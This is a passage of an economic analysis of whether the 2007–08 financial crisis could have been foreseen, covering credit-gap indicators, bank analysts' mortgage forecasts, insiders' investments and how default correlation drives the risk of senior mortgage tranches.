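The share of crises that an indicator predicts is easily confused with the share of its alarms that are correct. Banking crises begin in only about 4 percent of country-years, which leaves many quiet years in which an indicator can give false alarms. It can therefore predict most crises even if most of its alarms are false.

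### The indicator that existed in 2002

Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, tested such a rule five years before the crisis. They used annual data from 1960 to 1999 for 34 countries, which had 38 banking crises from 1970 onwards. Their main measure was the credit gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and its trend. One year of very fast lending or several years of moderately fast lending can open a gap. To avoid hindsight, they calculated each year's trend using only data up to that year.

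The alarm worked best with a threshold gap of about 4 percentage points. At that threshold, it flagged 79 percent of crises at a one-year horizon and gave false alarms in just under a fifth of quiet years. A rule based only on a single year's credit growth flagged about as many crises but gave roughly twice as many false alarms.

Because crises are rare, false alarms in a fifth of quiet years far outnumber correct ones. If crises begin in 4 of every 100 country-years, this rule catches about 3 of them and gives about 18 false alarms, so only one alarm in seven is followed by a crisis within a year. Borio and Lowe therefore tried also requiring share prices to be at least 40 percent above trend. False alarms fell to about 5 percent of quiet years, but the rule now caught only 42 percent of crises. Over a three-year horizon it caught 55 percent and gave even fewer false alarms. Borio and Lowe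 thought it was easier to see that a crisis was likely than to predict when it would come.

The method had weaknesses that mattered for the United States. Borio and Lowe wanted to use property prices, because property is the main security for bank loans, but few countries had long enough records, so they used share prices from two years earlier instead. American shares had fallen heavily between 2000 and 2002, so the stricter version of the alarm would probably not have sounded in 2005, in the middle of a housing boom. The credit gap alone did not have this problem, but it gave many more false alarms. Borio and Lowe also counted an alarm as correct if it first sounded in the year of the crisis, when it would often have been too late to act.

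### Longer records, compiled after the crisis

*Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Schularick and Taylor, 2012) used yearly figures on bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008, and found that the previous five years of lending, adjusted for inflation, helped to predict a crisis. If real lending grew 7 percentage points a year faster than usual for five years, the chance that a crisis would begin in the following year rose by 2.8 points, from just under 4 percent to about 7 percent. This is a large relative increase but a small absolute one, and an official who knew of it might reasonably have let the boom continue.

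One way to judge such a model is by how often it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen crisis year than to a randomly chosen quiet year. Guessing would succeed half the time, while Schularick and Taylor's model succeeded 72 percent of the time. For the years after 1983, it succeeded 76 percent of the time when they estimated it on the whole record and 65 percent when they used only earlier data for each forecast. The 65 percent figure, which is better than guessing but far from reliable, is the fairer guide to what a forecaster could have achieved.

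They also found that crises come in international waves. A version of the model that included an effect for each year, shared by all countries, succeeded 95 percent of the time. Nobody can use that version to forecast, because a year's effect is unknown until the year is over. But its success suggests that much of what a purely national indicator misses is a common factor acting on many countries at once.

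Their measure of credit was not ideal for the American boom. It counted loans on banks' books and excluded finance companies, so it left out many of the mortgages that lenders such as New Century made and Wall Street turned into bonds.

Henry Paulson, Ben Bernanke and Timothy Geithner, who led the American response to the crisis, have all held that crises are largely unpredictable. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues tested that view in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), using data from 42 countries since 1950. They defined a household "red zone", which a country enters when, over the same three years, household debt grows by more than 7.6 percent of GDP (the top fifth of all country-years) and house prices rise by more than about 13.5 percent after inflation (the top third). A separate red zone for businesses uses company debt and share prices.

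The table shows the percentage of country-years after which a crisis began within three years.

| House price growth | Slowest fifth for household debt growth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Fastest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest third | 9.5 | 4.8 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| Middle third | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 16.2 | 13.1 |
| Fastest third | 2.7 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 17.4 | 36.8 |

The bottom row is the most useful. A crisis followed more than a third of the time when house prices and household debt both rose fast, but almost never when only house prices did. So someone who accepted Robert Shiller's evidence about house prices still needed to look at debt to judge the danger to banks. The business red zone was a slightly stronger signal, with a crisis following 45 percent of the time. Countries were in both zones at once in only 19 country-years, including Japan in 1988–89 and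 Spain and Iceland in 2005–07, and a crisis followed 15 of them.

The household red zone preceded 48 percent of crises. Greenwood and colleagues also tested a looser "yellow zone", which preceded 73 percent, but a crisis followed only 23 percent of its alarms. The household red zone predicted crises in developed countries but had almost no predictive value in developing ones, although the sample for developing countries was small.

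### What an analyst could have calculated in 2006

The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, but of these three studies, only Borio and Lowe's existed at the time. Schularick and Taylor first circulated theirs, *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, as a working paper in November 2009. Greenwood and colleagues defined the red zone later still, using international records of debt and past crises that other researchers had compiled or improved after 2008.

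A rule that researchers devise after a disaster may fit only that disaster. When Greenwood and colleagues checked for this by ending their data in 2000, the link between the household red zone and later crises became stronger, so it does not depend on the 2008 crisis. They also recalculated the thresholds for each year using only earlier data. Being in the household red zone then raised the chance of a crisis within three years by 24 percentage points, compared with 30 in the main analysis. They concluded that economists and officials could have understood the danger better "if they had asked the right questions".

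The claim is fair, because in 2002 Borio and Lowe had already proposed combining credit and asset prices and said they would have preferred property prices. A central bank with a research department could have collected house prices for the dozen or so countries with good records and tested the idea. The general danger of a banking crisis after a boom in mortgage debt was at least an unexamined risk, as defined earlier, and the BIS researchers had partly examined it.

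But the evidence would have looked less convincing in 2006 than it does now. Many countries had entered the household red zone since the late 1990s, and no crisis had yet followed. An analyst who updated the test each year would have seen the indicator's record worsen as the danger grew. In the United States, an official who raised the alarm in 2002 would also have looked wrong until the crisis began in 2007. With a three-year horizon, the American alarms of 2004, 2005 and 2006 count as hits and those of 2002 and 2003 as false alarms.

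These indicators also could not show whether AAA tranches were safe, because they measure debt and prices but not how banks packaged the debt or who held it.

### Why the indicators did not show who would suffer most

The economists Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel reached a much more sceptical conclusion. In a VoxEU summary of their research, they asked why the 2008–09 recession hit countries such as Iceland and Latvia so hard while China and Brazil escaped lightly. They took the causes that other researchers had proposed and tested them together, using figures from 2006 or earlier. Many of the published results disappeared when they changed the set of countries or their measure of the crisis's severity.

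Rose and Spiegel then plotted the six most successful measures against each country's economic growth in 2008–09. These were the balance of trade and other payments with the rest of the world, the strictness of credit regulation, the growth of bank credit, the rise in stock market value, the share of trade done with the United States, and income per head. None was closely related to how badly a country fared. Loose credit regulation had the most consistent link with a bad recession. But when they applied their best model to the global downturns of 1991 and 2001, loose regulation often went with a milder recession.

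They also pointed out that Australia, Canada and South Africa came through well despite fast credit growth, while Japan, Germany and Portugal did badly even though their house prices had fallen. They thought an early-warning system that can't explain which countries a crisis hits is unlikely to predict when one will come, which is harder.

That last step is doubtful, because an indicator can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that every country had a credit boom in 2006 and a banking crisis in 2008. Credit booms would have predicted the crisis perfectly, but they could not explain why some countries suffered more than others. Now suppose that countries that borrow heavily from abroad always suffer most in a global slump. Foreign borrowing would show which countries would suffer most, but it might stay high for decades and so would not show when the slump would begin.

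The tests also measure different outcomes. Greenwood and colleagues predicted whether a banking crisis would begin, using about 50 crises over six decades, while Rose and Spiegel tried to explain the depth of a recession using a single global event. A recession can spread to a country through falling exports or losses on foreign assets, even without a boom at home. German banks, for example, had bought AAA tranches of the Citigroup deal.

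Germany also shows how a common factor can partly make up for what a country's own indicators miss. Germany was nowhere near either red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues added that share to their model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years came to 37 percent. Its crisis began in 2008. The same model's estimate for the United States rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. The model had already been fitted to data that included the crisis, so nobody could have produced these estimates at the time.

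Australia and Canada are weaker counter-examples than they seem. If a little more than a third of credit booms are followed by a crisis, we should expect a few well-known cases where none occurs. Rose and Spiegel's results are better evidence against using these indicators to rank countries by how much they will suffer. For an American official in 2005, though, the risk at home mattered more, and the historical record of credit booms was more relevant to that.

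### What 100 alarms are worth

Of the 114 country-years in the household red zone, 42 (about 37%) were followed by a crisis within three years. Whether a risk of that size justifies action depends on what precaution costs and how well it works.

Greenwood and colleagues assumed that a banking crisis costs 150 percent of a year's GDP in total, because output usually stays below its old path permanently. They took this from a review by the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators, which averaged several studies and got 145 percent. If a precaution, such as making banks hold more capital, reduced the damage by 30 percent, it would save 45 percent of a year's GDP in each crisis. If each alarm were a separate decision, 37 correct alarms out of 100 would save 1,665 percent of a year's GDP in total. That would justify spending up to about 26 percent of a year's GDP on each of the 63 false alarms.

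This is too generous, because alarms come in consecutive years. The 42 correct alarms preceded only 21 different crises, and a government can soften each crisis only once. It must also pay for the precaution in every year of alarm, including the years before a real crisis. There are about 18 separate crises for every 100 years of alarm. At that rate, preventing 30 percent of their damage is worth about 8 percent of GDP per year of alarm, so the precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

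For comparison, Greenwood and colleagues considered a forceful measure that costs 1 percent of GDP a year for two years if no crisis comes. They calculated that a government with this option should act on a warning threshold low enough to catch 68 percent of crises, even though a crisis would follow only 31 percent of the warnings.

The 30 percent figure is an assumption, and it is the weak point of the calculation. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledged that no rigorous estimates exist of how much such measures reduce the damage relative to what they cost. If the true figure were 3 percent, the most a government should pay would fall to about 0.8 percent of GDP for each year of alarm, and the same measure would no longer be worth its cost. The estimated cost of a crisis may also be too high, since output just before a crash is often above what the economy can sustain.

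They also found that growth after false alarms was close to normal, and took this as a hint that false alarms do little harm. This is weak evidence because governments mostly let the boom run in those cases, so it doesn't show how much harm restraint would have done.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on who responds to it. Borio and Lowe expected a central bank to face heavy criticism if it raised interest rates on a false alarm, but thought bank supervisors could tighten their standards on weaker evidence. The US Federal Reserve could do both. Raising interest rates would have slowed the whole economy. Requiring lenders to check borrowers' incomes would have done far less harm, so it would have been worth doing even if the chance of a crisis were much lower than one in three.

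## What mortgage analysts wrote and how insiders invested

Analysts at investment banks and rating agencies went beyond national figures on debt and house prices, using records of individual loans and statistical models of default to estimate how a housing slump would affect particular mortgage bonds. Their reports show what they expected in 2005 and 2006. The homes and shares that people in the industry bought for themselves help show whether they believed those forecasts.

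### Worse loans or falling prices

In the autumn of 2008, four economists at the Federal Reserve tried to work out what investors had got wrong. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, split the growth of foreclosures into two parts:

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. The growth in foreclosures equals their sensitivity to house prices multiplied by the change in prices. If each 1 percent fall in prices adds half a percentage point to the foreclosure rate, a 10 percent fall adds 5 points. An investor could underestimate the rise in foreclosures by misjudging how borrowers respond to falling prices, or by not expecting prices to fall.

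House prices affect foreclosures through equity, the value of a home minus the debt on it. An owner in financial trouble can usually sell or refinance only while some equity remains. Foreclosures therefore stay low while prices rise, even among borrowers in serious trouble, and climb quickly once prices fall.

Many people blamed the crisis on worse lending, and the loans had become riskier. In 2000, about 10 percent of new subprime loans went to borrowers who had a second mortgage or had borrowed at least 90 percent of the home's value in total, and by 2006 more than half did. The share of loans without full proof of income or assets rose from about 20 percent in 1999 to more than 35 percent.

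These changes were too small to explain the rise in defaults that followed. Of the subprime loans made from 1999 to 2004, 4.6 percent defaulted within a year, compared with 9.3 percent of those made in 2005 and 2006. When Gerardi and colleagues fitted a model to the earlier loans and applied it to the later ones, it predicted a default rate of only 4.55 percent. Nicholas Souleles, an economist who discussed the paper, pointed out that the model included few combinations of risk factors, such as a low credit score together with missing documents. He thought the result was a lower limit on how much the decline in lending standards had contributed to defaults.

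### What the data of 2004 could show

Gerardi and colleagues then fitted default models using only data up to the end of 2004, as an analyst could have done at the start of 2005, and entered the house prices that actually followed. No analyst knew those prices in advance, so the exercise tests only whether an analyst could have measured in time how sensitive defaults were to house prices.

The industry's usual database had two faults as a basis for predicting defaults. It contained few loans made before 1999, so it covered almost only years when house prices were rising. It also tracked loans rather than people, so a borrower who refinanced twice and then lost the house would appear as two successes and one failure. The model that Gerardi and colleagues fitted to this database predicted that the share of loans defaulting within three years would rise from 7.9 percent for those made in 2004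 to 9.3 percent for those made in 2005, but the actual increase was far larger.

Property records from Massachusetts were better because they followed each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure and went back to 1990, during a slump in which the state's house prices fell by more than 20 percent. Gerardi and colleagues fitted one model to all the records up to 2004 and another to only the last five years of that period. The table shows how much of the actual foreclosure rate among subprime home buyers each model predicted up to the end of 2007.

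| Data behind the model | Buyers of 2004 | Buyers of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004, including the slump | A little over half | About a third |
| 2000–04, rising prices only | About 85% | 63% |

The model based on the shorter record did better, even though that record contained no slump. In the shorter record, buyers with subprime loans were 5.5 times as likely as other buyers to lose their homes, compared with 3.4 times in the longer record, where few subprime buyers had lived through a fall in prices. The shorter record also included owners with a little equity and owners with a lot, and the difference between them was enough to estimate what would happen to owners with none.

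Souleles objected that this estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and that nobody could have known beforehand which shape would work. Gerardi and colleagues partly agreed, writing that an analyst who chose the model with the lowest predicted default rates could have stayed optimistic. But all their models predicted a sharp rise in defaults if prices fell. Analysts could therefore have seen that subprime loans were sensitive to house prices, although the full size of the risk was hard to measure. As far as Gerardi and colleagues could tell, few in the industry used public property records like those from Massachusetts.

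### What five banks told their clients

Some analysts had already made good estimates of the sensitivity. Gerardi and colleagues read reports from J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers, and refer to the banks as A to E without saying which is which. In August 2005, Bank B's analysts assigned probabilities to five scenarios for a typical deal backed by new subprime loans.

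| Scenario | House prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year for the life of the deal | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year for the life of the deal | 15% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% |
| Pessimistic | No growth for three years, then 5% a year | 15% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% |

Bank B's analysts thought the meltdown scenario had a one in twenty chance of happening, and calculated that the deal would lose 17.1 percent of its original value if it did. House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in that scenario. By the autumn of 2008, comparable deals seemed likely to lose between 17 and 22 percent, close to the analysts' estimate.

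The analysts did not discuss the meltdown's consequences, although their tables implied widespread defaults and downgrades. The omission made some sense for an investor interested only in the average outcome, because a 5 percent chance of losing 17.1 percent adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the expected loss. But that probability is extremely high for an AAA security.

In a deal layered like Citigroup's CMLTI 2006-NC2, and ignoring any further cushions, a 17.1 percent loss would have wiped out the equity and about three quarters of the mezzanine layer but left the AAA layer intact. The same fall in prices would also have hit the mezzanine layers of other deals, and ABS CDOs consisted largely of those layers. A reader of Bank B's report who knew how CDOs worked could have concluded that the CDOs' AAA tranches had roughly a 5 percent chance of heavy losses. Gerardi and colleagues found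 no report from 2005 or 2006 that set out all of this reasoning. Assigning such a low probability to a shared disaster also lowers the default correlation that a model produces.

Other analysts had no national slump to study, so they compared cities. In April 2006, Bank C's analysts pointed to Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen 6 percent since borrowers took out their loans and 20 percent of the loans were behind on payments. In Bakersfield, California, prices had risen 88 percent and only 2 percent were behind. Extending their estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices would have given a delinquency rate of 35 percent and losses of 4 percent after two years. The actual figures for loans made in 2005 were 39 percent and 4.27 percent.

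Bank A's analysts were more cautious at first. In June 2005 they declined to project losses for falls in house prices steeper than 2.5 percent a year, because their data contained no meaningful declines. By December they had modelled falls of up to 30 percent. In October they also warned that a downgrade of highly rated bonds might be "disastrous" for investors who had to report their holdings at market prices, even if the bonds never defaulted. They gave this warning only a brief passage, but something close to it happened in the summer of 2007.

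The same analysts thought a national fall in house prices was a remote possibility. National prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972. Regional slumps had come with deep regional recessions, and few economists expected a recession. An analyst at Bank D wrote that prices would "rust but not bust". Bank E's analysts disagreed, pointing out that inflation-adjusted house prices had often fallen.

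In August 2005, a 5 percent probability of such a fall in house prices was too low but not absurd. Three decades of national price data contained no fall like it, and only a longer record like Robert Shiller's, or a comparison of prices with rents, showed how unusual the boom was. The optimism was harder to defend once prices were falling. In December 2006, the title of Bank C's update on house prices mentioned "early stabilization signs". The bank described the signs as "stronger" in January 2007 and prices as "near the bottom" in September. The title of its November update began with "UGLY!"

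### Standard & Poor's stress tests

Standard & Poor's made a different mistake. In September 2005 its analysts modeled a two-year fall in house prices of 30 percent for half the loans in a pool and 10 percent for the other half. They assumed the economy would slow without a recession, the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates, and a strong recovery would follow in 2008. They projected that the pool would lose a total of 5.8 percent of its value and that no tranche rated BBB or higher would default or be downgraded.

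Bank A's analysts ran the same scenario in December 2005 and projected losses more than twice as large. They wrote that S&P's figures "greatly understate the risk". In May 2006 S&P published a harsher test that assumed a mild recession in 2007 and left out the interest rate cut and the strong recovery. S&P's analysts still expected no downgrades of A-rated bonds and few of BBB bonds, and they called the scenario highly unlikely.

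S&P projected losses of about 3.4 percent for the first three years, in line with actual losses. Its analysts misjudged the later losses, which came as more borrowers ran out of ways to avoid foreclosure.

The economist Deborah Lucas, who also discussed the paper, doubted that S&P had misjudged how borrowers respond to prices. She thought it more likely that S&P had misjudged how often mortgages would default together. That mistake could explain why its ratings were too high, but not why its loss estimate was only 5.8 percent. For a given fall in house prices, the average loss on the pool depends on how borrowers react, and correlation affects only how widely losses might vary around that average. S&P's low estimate was an unexamined risk as defined earlier, because Bank A's analysts had tested the same scenario and found the problem within three months.

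### The homes that securitisation managers bought

Deborah Lucas objected more generally to using the banks' reports, calling such research "a sales tool". Analysts seldom tell clients to sell, and giving a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advising them to sell mortgage bonds. If she is right, the 5 percent may reflect what Bank B wanted its clients to think rather than what its analysts believed.

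People have less reason to mislead anyone when they buy their own homes. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) collected the names of 400 people who registered for the American Securitization Forum's conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents or managing directors at banks, lenders and investment firms, and their work included pricing and trading mortgage securities. Cheng and colleagues used public records to trace every home these people owned between 2000 and 2010.

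They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. The stock analysts worked for similar firms and also earned bonuses during the boom. The lawyers matched the managers in age and location. If the managers had known a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least bought fewer than the other groups.

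The table shows how many second homes, or more expensive replacement homes, each group bought per 100 homeowners.

| Year | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, only the gap with stock analysts in 2005 was too large to be explained by chance. The managers did not sell early either. In 2005, 2.4 per 100 managers sold a home without replacing it, compared with 4.4 per 100 stock analysts and 6.0 per 100 lawyers.

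Over the whole period, the managers' housing investments returned 4.5 percentage points less than the stock analysts'. About 2.7 points of the gap came from when and where the managers bought and sold. Managers at firms that created and sold mortgage securities did worse than those who worked for investors, and staff at the firms whose shares fell most did worse than staff at the firms that held up best. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the sellers secretly knew house prices would collapse.

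A manager might still have expected a crash and bought anyway, to enjoy the house or to leave the lender with the loss. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of this. The managers typically borrowed about 80 percent of the price throughout the period, and did not favour states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. They spent about as much on homes relative to their incomes as before the boom, although the income data are poor. They sold more homes than the other groups in 2007 and 2008, but mostly after losing their jobs.

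Cheng and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing through the stock market. The managers were not subprime borrowers, and what they paid for their own homes does not show what they thought of loans to people with weak credit. A manager could have been confident about house prices in general and still have known that the loans in a particular deal were bad. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who worked on CDOs called them garbage.

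In a 2012 draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong found that real estate lawyers had bought less aggressively than the managers and had done better. They concluded that the crash was not simply bad luck, since a well-informed group outside Wall Street had been more careful. The published article omits the lawyers, so this result deserves less weight. The draft also found no clear difference between the managers and the stock analysts, so the evidence that the managers did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better.

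### Executives and their shares

Senior executives knew more than mid-level managers about their own firms, and American law requires them to report trades in their firms' shares. Adebambo, Brockman and Yan (2015), in *Anticipating the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, compared these trades with the holdings of large investors and the recommendations of stock analysts. The investors and analysts showed some awareness of the danger, since they preferred shares of non-financial companies to shares of financial ones. Executives of financial firms showed no such awareness, and on balance they bought more of their own firms' shares than executives elsewhere did.

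These results suggest that people outside the banks judged the risk better than people inside. But share purchases are a less reliable guide to beliefs than home purchases. Executives may buy their own bank's shares out of loyalty or to reassure other shareholders, and investors may avoid bank shares for reasons unrelated to mortgages.

Akin, Marín and Peydró (2020), in *Anticipating the Financial Crisis*, also studied insiders' trades, but only at banks, and took a darker view. In *Was the financial crisis anticipated*, a summary of their work from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they describe a conflict of interest in which insiders sell their own bank's shares because they expect their excessive risk-taking to cause large losses. They contrast these insiders with other employees of the same bank "who did not or could not see what was coming". Both studies could be right if a small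 group of executives at the most exposed banks knew more than their colleagues and sold, while financial executives on average bought.

### Those who bet against mortgages

A few investors expected the collapse and bought insurance against it. John Paulson's hedge fund, Paulson & Co, made $15 billion for its clients in 2007 by betting against mortgage securities. Most of the market disagreed with these investors for a long time. According to Gerardi and colleagues, the cost of insuring BBB tranches made from 2005 loans did not change throughout 2006, even though house prices had begun to fall.

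Choosing investors to study after they have profited has the same flaw as listing only the warnings that came true. Judging the short sellers' reasoning would require a record of it from before the crisis, with specific predictions.

Douglas Lucas, who covered CDOs at UBS, recalls in stories.finance's *The 2007-08 Subprime Mortgage Meltdown, Personally* that his colleague Tom Zimmerman began warning about the quality of home loans in 2005. On February 27, 2007, Zimmerman published a list of six subprime bonds, all rated at the lowest investment grade, that he said would default. To estimate a loan pool's lifetime defaults, he added the defaults so far to those he expected from borrowers who were behind on payments, then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the pool's age. For a one-year-old pool the number was five, because lifetime defaults had historically been about five times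 those of the first year.

UBS eventually lost $45 billion on subprime securities. A law firm that examined the losses in 2008 found that the bank had not sufficiently discussed or acted on concerns about subprime, even though its own researchers had published reports. Zimmerman's February 2007 forecast therefore counts as a dismissed warning. It was specific and dated, and it came from inside a bank that could have sold or insured its holdings. But it was not far ahead of the market, since the newest BBB index had already fallen to 67 on the day he published it. His 2005 warnings are harder to assess because a colleague recounted them from memory many years later.

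Douglas Lucas was one of the most pessimistic analysts at any bank, but he still badly underestimated how much the AAA holders would lose. In December 2007, months after the first mass downgrades, he used Zimmerman's bond-by-bond forecasts to estimate losses on 208 CDOs. He calculated that 86 percent of their most senior AAA tranches would default, and that the senior tranches as a whole would lose 43 percent of their value. When he presented the figures to Paulson, Paulson called them ridiculously optimistic and said that every one of the tranches would default. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia later put the losses at between 67 and 76 percent.

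### Bad incentives or mistaken beliefs

The case for bad incentives is strongest for the people who made the loans. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Benjamin Keys and others that compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, which lenders used as an informal cutoff. Borrowers just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but their loans were 10 to 25 percent more likely to default. The usual explanation is that loans above the cutoff were easier to sell to Wall Street, so lenders checked them less carefully.

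Pay gave executives a similar reason to take risks. The top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers took out large sums in performance pay between 2000 and 2008, before both firms collapsed. But Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis. Those banks should have done better if pay had been the main problem.

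Others put more weight on mistaken beliefs. Foote, Gerardi and Willen argued in 2012 that borrowers and investors underestimated the chance of a large fall in house prices. In the World Economic Forum's *Two myths about the 2008 crisis*, the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer accept that banks and rating agencies behaved badly, but argue this was not the main cause. Households, banks, investors and policymakers were all optimistic about housing, and the stock market rewarded banks that bet on it. Several banks kept the top tranches of their own CDOs, whereas a bank that understood the danger and cared only about its fees would have sold everything it could.

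Gennaioli and Shleifer also argue that people could have anticipated the crisis, but most of their evidence comes from after house prices began to fall. It supports their view that officials should have forced banks to raise capital before Lehman failed, but not the claim that an analyst in 2005 should have expected prices to fall.

Deborah Lucas offered a third explanation, that investors understood the danger and accepted it. By 2004 the extra interest that investors demanded on risky debt had fallen to less than half its historical average, and it stayed low until mid-2007. Either investors expected few defaults or they had become unusually willing to take risks. She favoured the latter, because companies were issuing much more risky debt, and such booms had usually led to more defaults. Her view is plausible for hedge funds that bought junior tranches, but less so for buyers of AAA tranches,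 who earned little extra interest and had no obvious reason to risk ruin.

Incentives and beliefs also reinforced each other. While house prices rose, careless lending seemed harmless because it caused few losses, and people whose bonuses depended on new deals had little reason to question it. In November 2007, Douglas Lucas of UBS told a conference that the bond insurer Ambac would lose $3.75 billion on CDOs. Ambac's chief executive called the analysis "outrageous". UBS's municipal bond department, which traded bonds that Ambac insured, complained to Lucas's manager, who backed him. Two months later Ambac announced a write-down of $3.5 billion.

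Pay and loan sales best explain why lenders made bad loans. Mistaken beliefs about house prices better explain why bankers held so much of the risk themselves and bought second homes at the top of the market. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing how Wall Street pays people may not be enough to prevent another crisis.

### Loans that were worse than their records

The main reply to the argument about beliefs is that investors had false information. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin studied how financial firms misrepresented the quality of the loans behind mortgage securities. Cheng and colleagues list that work among the evidence that selling loans led to lax screening. If the loan files were wrong, an investor with a sensible view of house prices and a sound model could still have underestimated the losses.

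Gerardi and colleagues found signs of this in the industry's main database. Loans recorded as exactly 80 percent of the home's value defaulted more often than loans recorded as slightly above or below that figure, probably because many of these borrowers had taken out a second mortgage that the database did not show. They paid no higher interest rate on the first loan, so investors apparently earned nothing for the extra risk.

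A $200,000 house might have a recorded mortgage of $160,000 and an unrecorded one of $40,000. If prices fall 10 percent, the house is worth $180,000. According to the file, the owner still has $20,000 of equity, but the owner actually owes $20,000 more than the house is worth and may not be able to sell or refinance.

Borrowers also lied about their incomes and about whether they intended to live in the house. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that lies about living there mattered because people abandon an investment property sooner than their own home. In 2008 UBS hired about half a dozen statisticians and physicists to predict mortgage losses with a rented supercomputer. According to stories.finance, much of their data was fraudulent, especially for the loans that defaulted, and Zimmerman's simple method gave much more accurate forecasts.

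Zimmerman's method worked because it relied on whether borrowers were paying, which a false application does not change. Misreporting therefore hid part of the risk from investors when they bought a new security, but much less of it a year later. For loans made in 2006, that was sometime in 2007, when investors already owned most of the securities. Misreporting never hid the risk from the brokers and lenders who had filled in the forms or chosen not to check them.

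No one can say how much of the loss came from false records and how much from falling prices. The better Massachusetts model left 37 percent of foreclosures among the 2005 buyers unexplained, and Gerardi and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was worse lending that the data did not show or a flaw in how the model treated prices. False records and falling prices also worked together. The owner in the example would have been safe if prices had kept rising, and an owner who really had 20 percent equity could have survived the first 10 percent fall in prices.

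## How default correlation determines the risk of a mortgage security

An analyst who knew the average default rate could estimate the expected loss on a pool of mortgages, but not the risk of its tranches. A senior tranche loses money only when far more loans than usual default at once. Rating a senior tranche therefore required a measure of default correlation and a model that used it to estimate the range of possible losses.

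### Measuring how often defaults coincide

Suppose that two loans each default with probability p, and that both default with probability J. Then:

default correlation = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p))

If the loans were independent, both would default with probability p², so the numerator is how much more often they default together than they would by chance. The denominator is the numerator's largest possible value, reached when the loans always default together and J = p. The result is 0 for independent loans and 1 for loans that always default together.

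In the earlier example of two bonds that each default 10 percent of the time, a default correlation of 0.2 makes J equal to 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2.8 percent. The senior claim, which fails only if both bonds default, fails 2.8 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The junior claim fails 17.2 percent of the time instead of 19 percent. A higher correlation moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one without changing their combined expected loss.

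Mistakes about correlation matter more in larger pools. Coval and colleagues add a third bond and a third claim. If the bonds are independent, the top claim fails 0.1 percent of the time, and if they always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time. Treating perfectly correlated bonds as independent would understate the top claim's risk tenfold with two bonds and a hundredfold with three.

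### How the Gaussian copula works

Real pools held thousands of loans, and nobody could estimate a separate J for every pair. Most modellers instead used a Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, and the Gaussian copula does this using the normal distribution, or bell curve. In 2000, David Li published the best-known paper applying it to defaults. *Actuarial Mathematics and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) recounts that Li had discussed the idea with Paul Embrechts at a conference in March 1999.

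The simplest version has one common factor and is older. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, set out results from technical notes of 1987 and 1991. The model works in four steps:

1. Draw a number Y from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is the common factor, and a low value means bad times for every borrower.
2. Draw a separate number Z for each loan from the same kind of curve. This is the loan's own shock, such as illness or a lost job.
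3. Combine them into a score for each loan, X = √a × Y + √(1 − a) × Z, where a is the asset correlation.
4. Count the loan as a default if X falls below a threshold c, chosen so that this happens with probability p. For a default probability of 5 percent, c is −1.645.

The name "asset correlation" comes from lending to companies, where X is the value of a company's assets and the company defaults if they are worth less than its debts. For a homeowner, X is a looser measure of financial health.

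Once Y is known, every loan has the same conditional default probability:

p(Y) = N((c − √a × Y) / √(1 − a))

Here N(x) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below x. With a default probability of 5 percent and an asset correlation of 0.16, 3.6 percent of loans default when the common factor is at its average. The share rises to 18 percent when the factor is two standard deviations below average and falls to 0.4 percent when it is two above.

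In a very large pool, the loans' own shocks cancel out, so the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(Y). Adding more loans cannot cancel the common factor. In Vasicek's example, a lender's loans have a 1 percent default probability and an asset correlation of 0.4. To keep its own chance of failure at one in a thousand, the lender needs enough capital to absorb a loss of about 31 percent of the portfolio. If losses followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, about 10 percent would be enough. According to a Bank of England handbook, regulators based part of Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, on this model.

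Asset correlation and default correlation can be very different. In Vasicek's example, the asset correlation is 0.4, but the default correlation is only about 0.08. Two borrowers' assets can often rise and fall together and still rarely both fall below the very low threshold for default. If the lender mistakenly entered 0.08 as the asset correlation, it would calculate that it needed capital to cover a loss of 6.5 percent instead of 31 percent.

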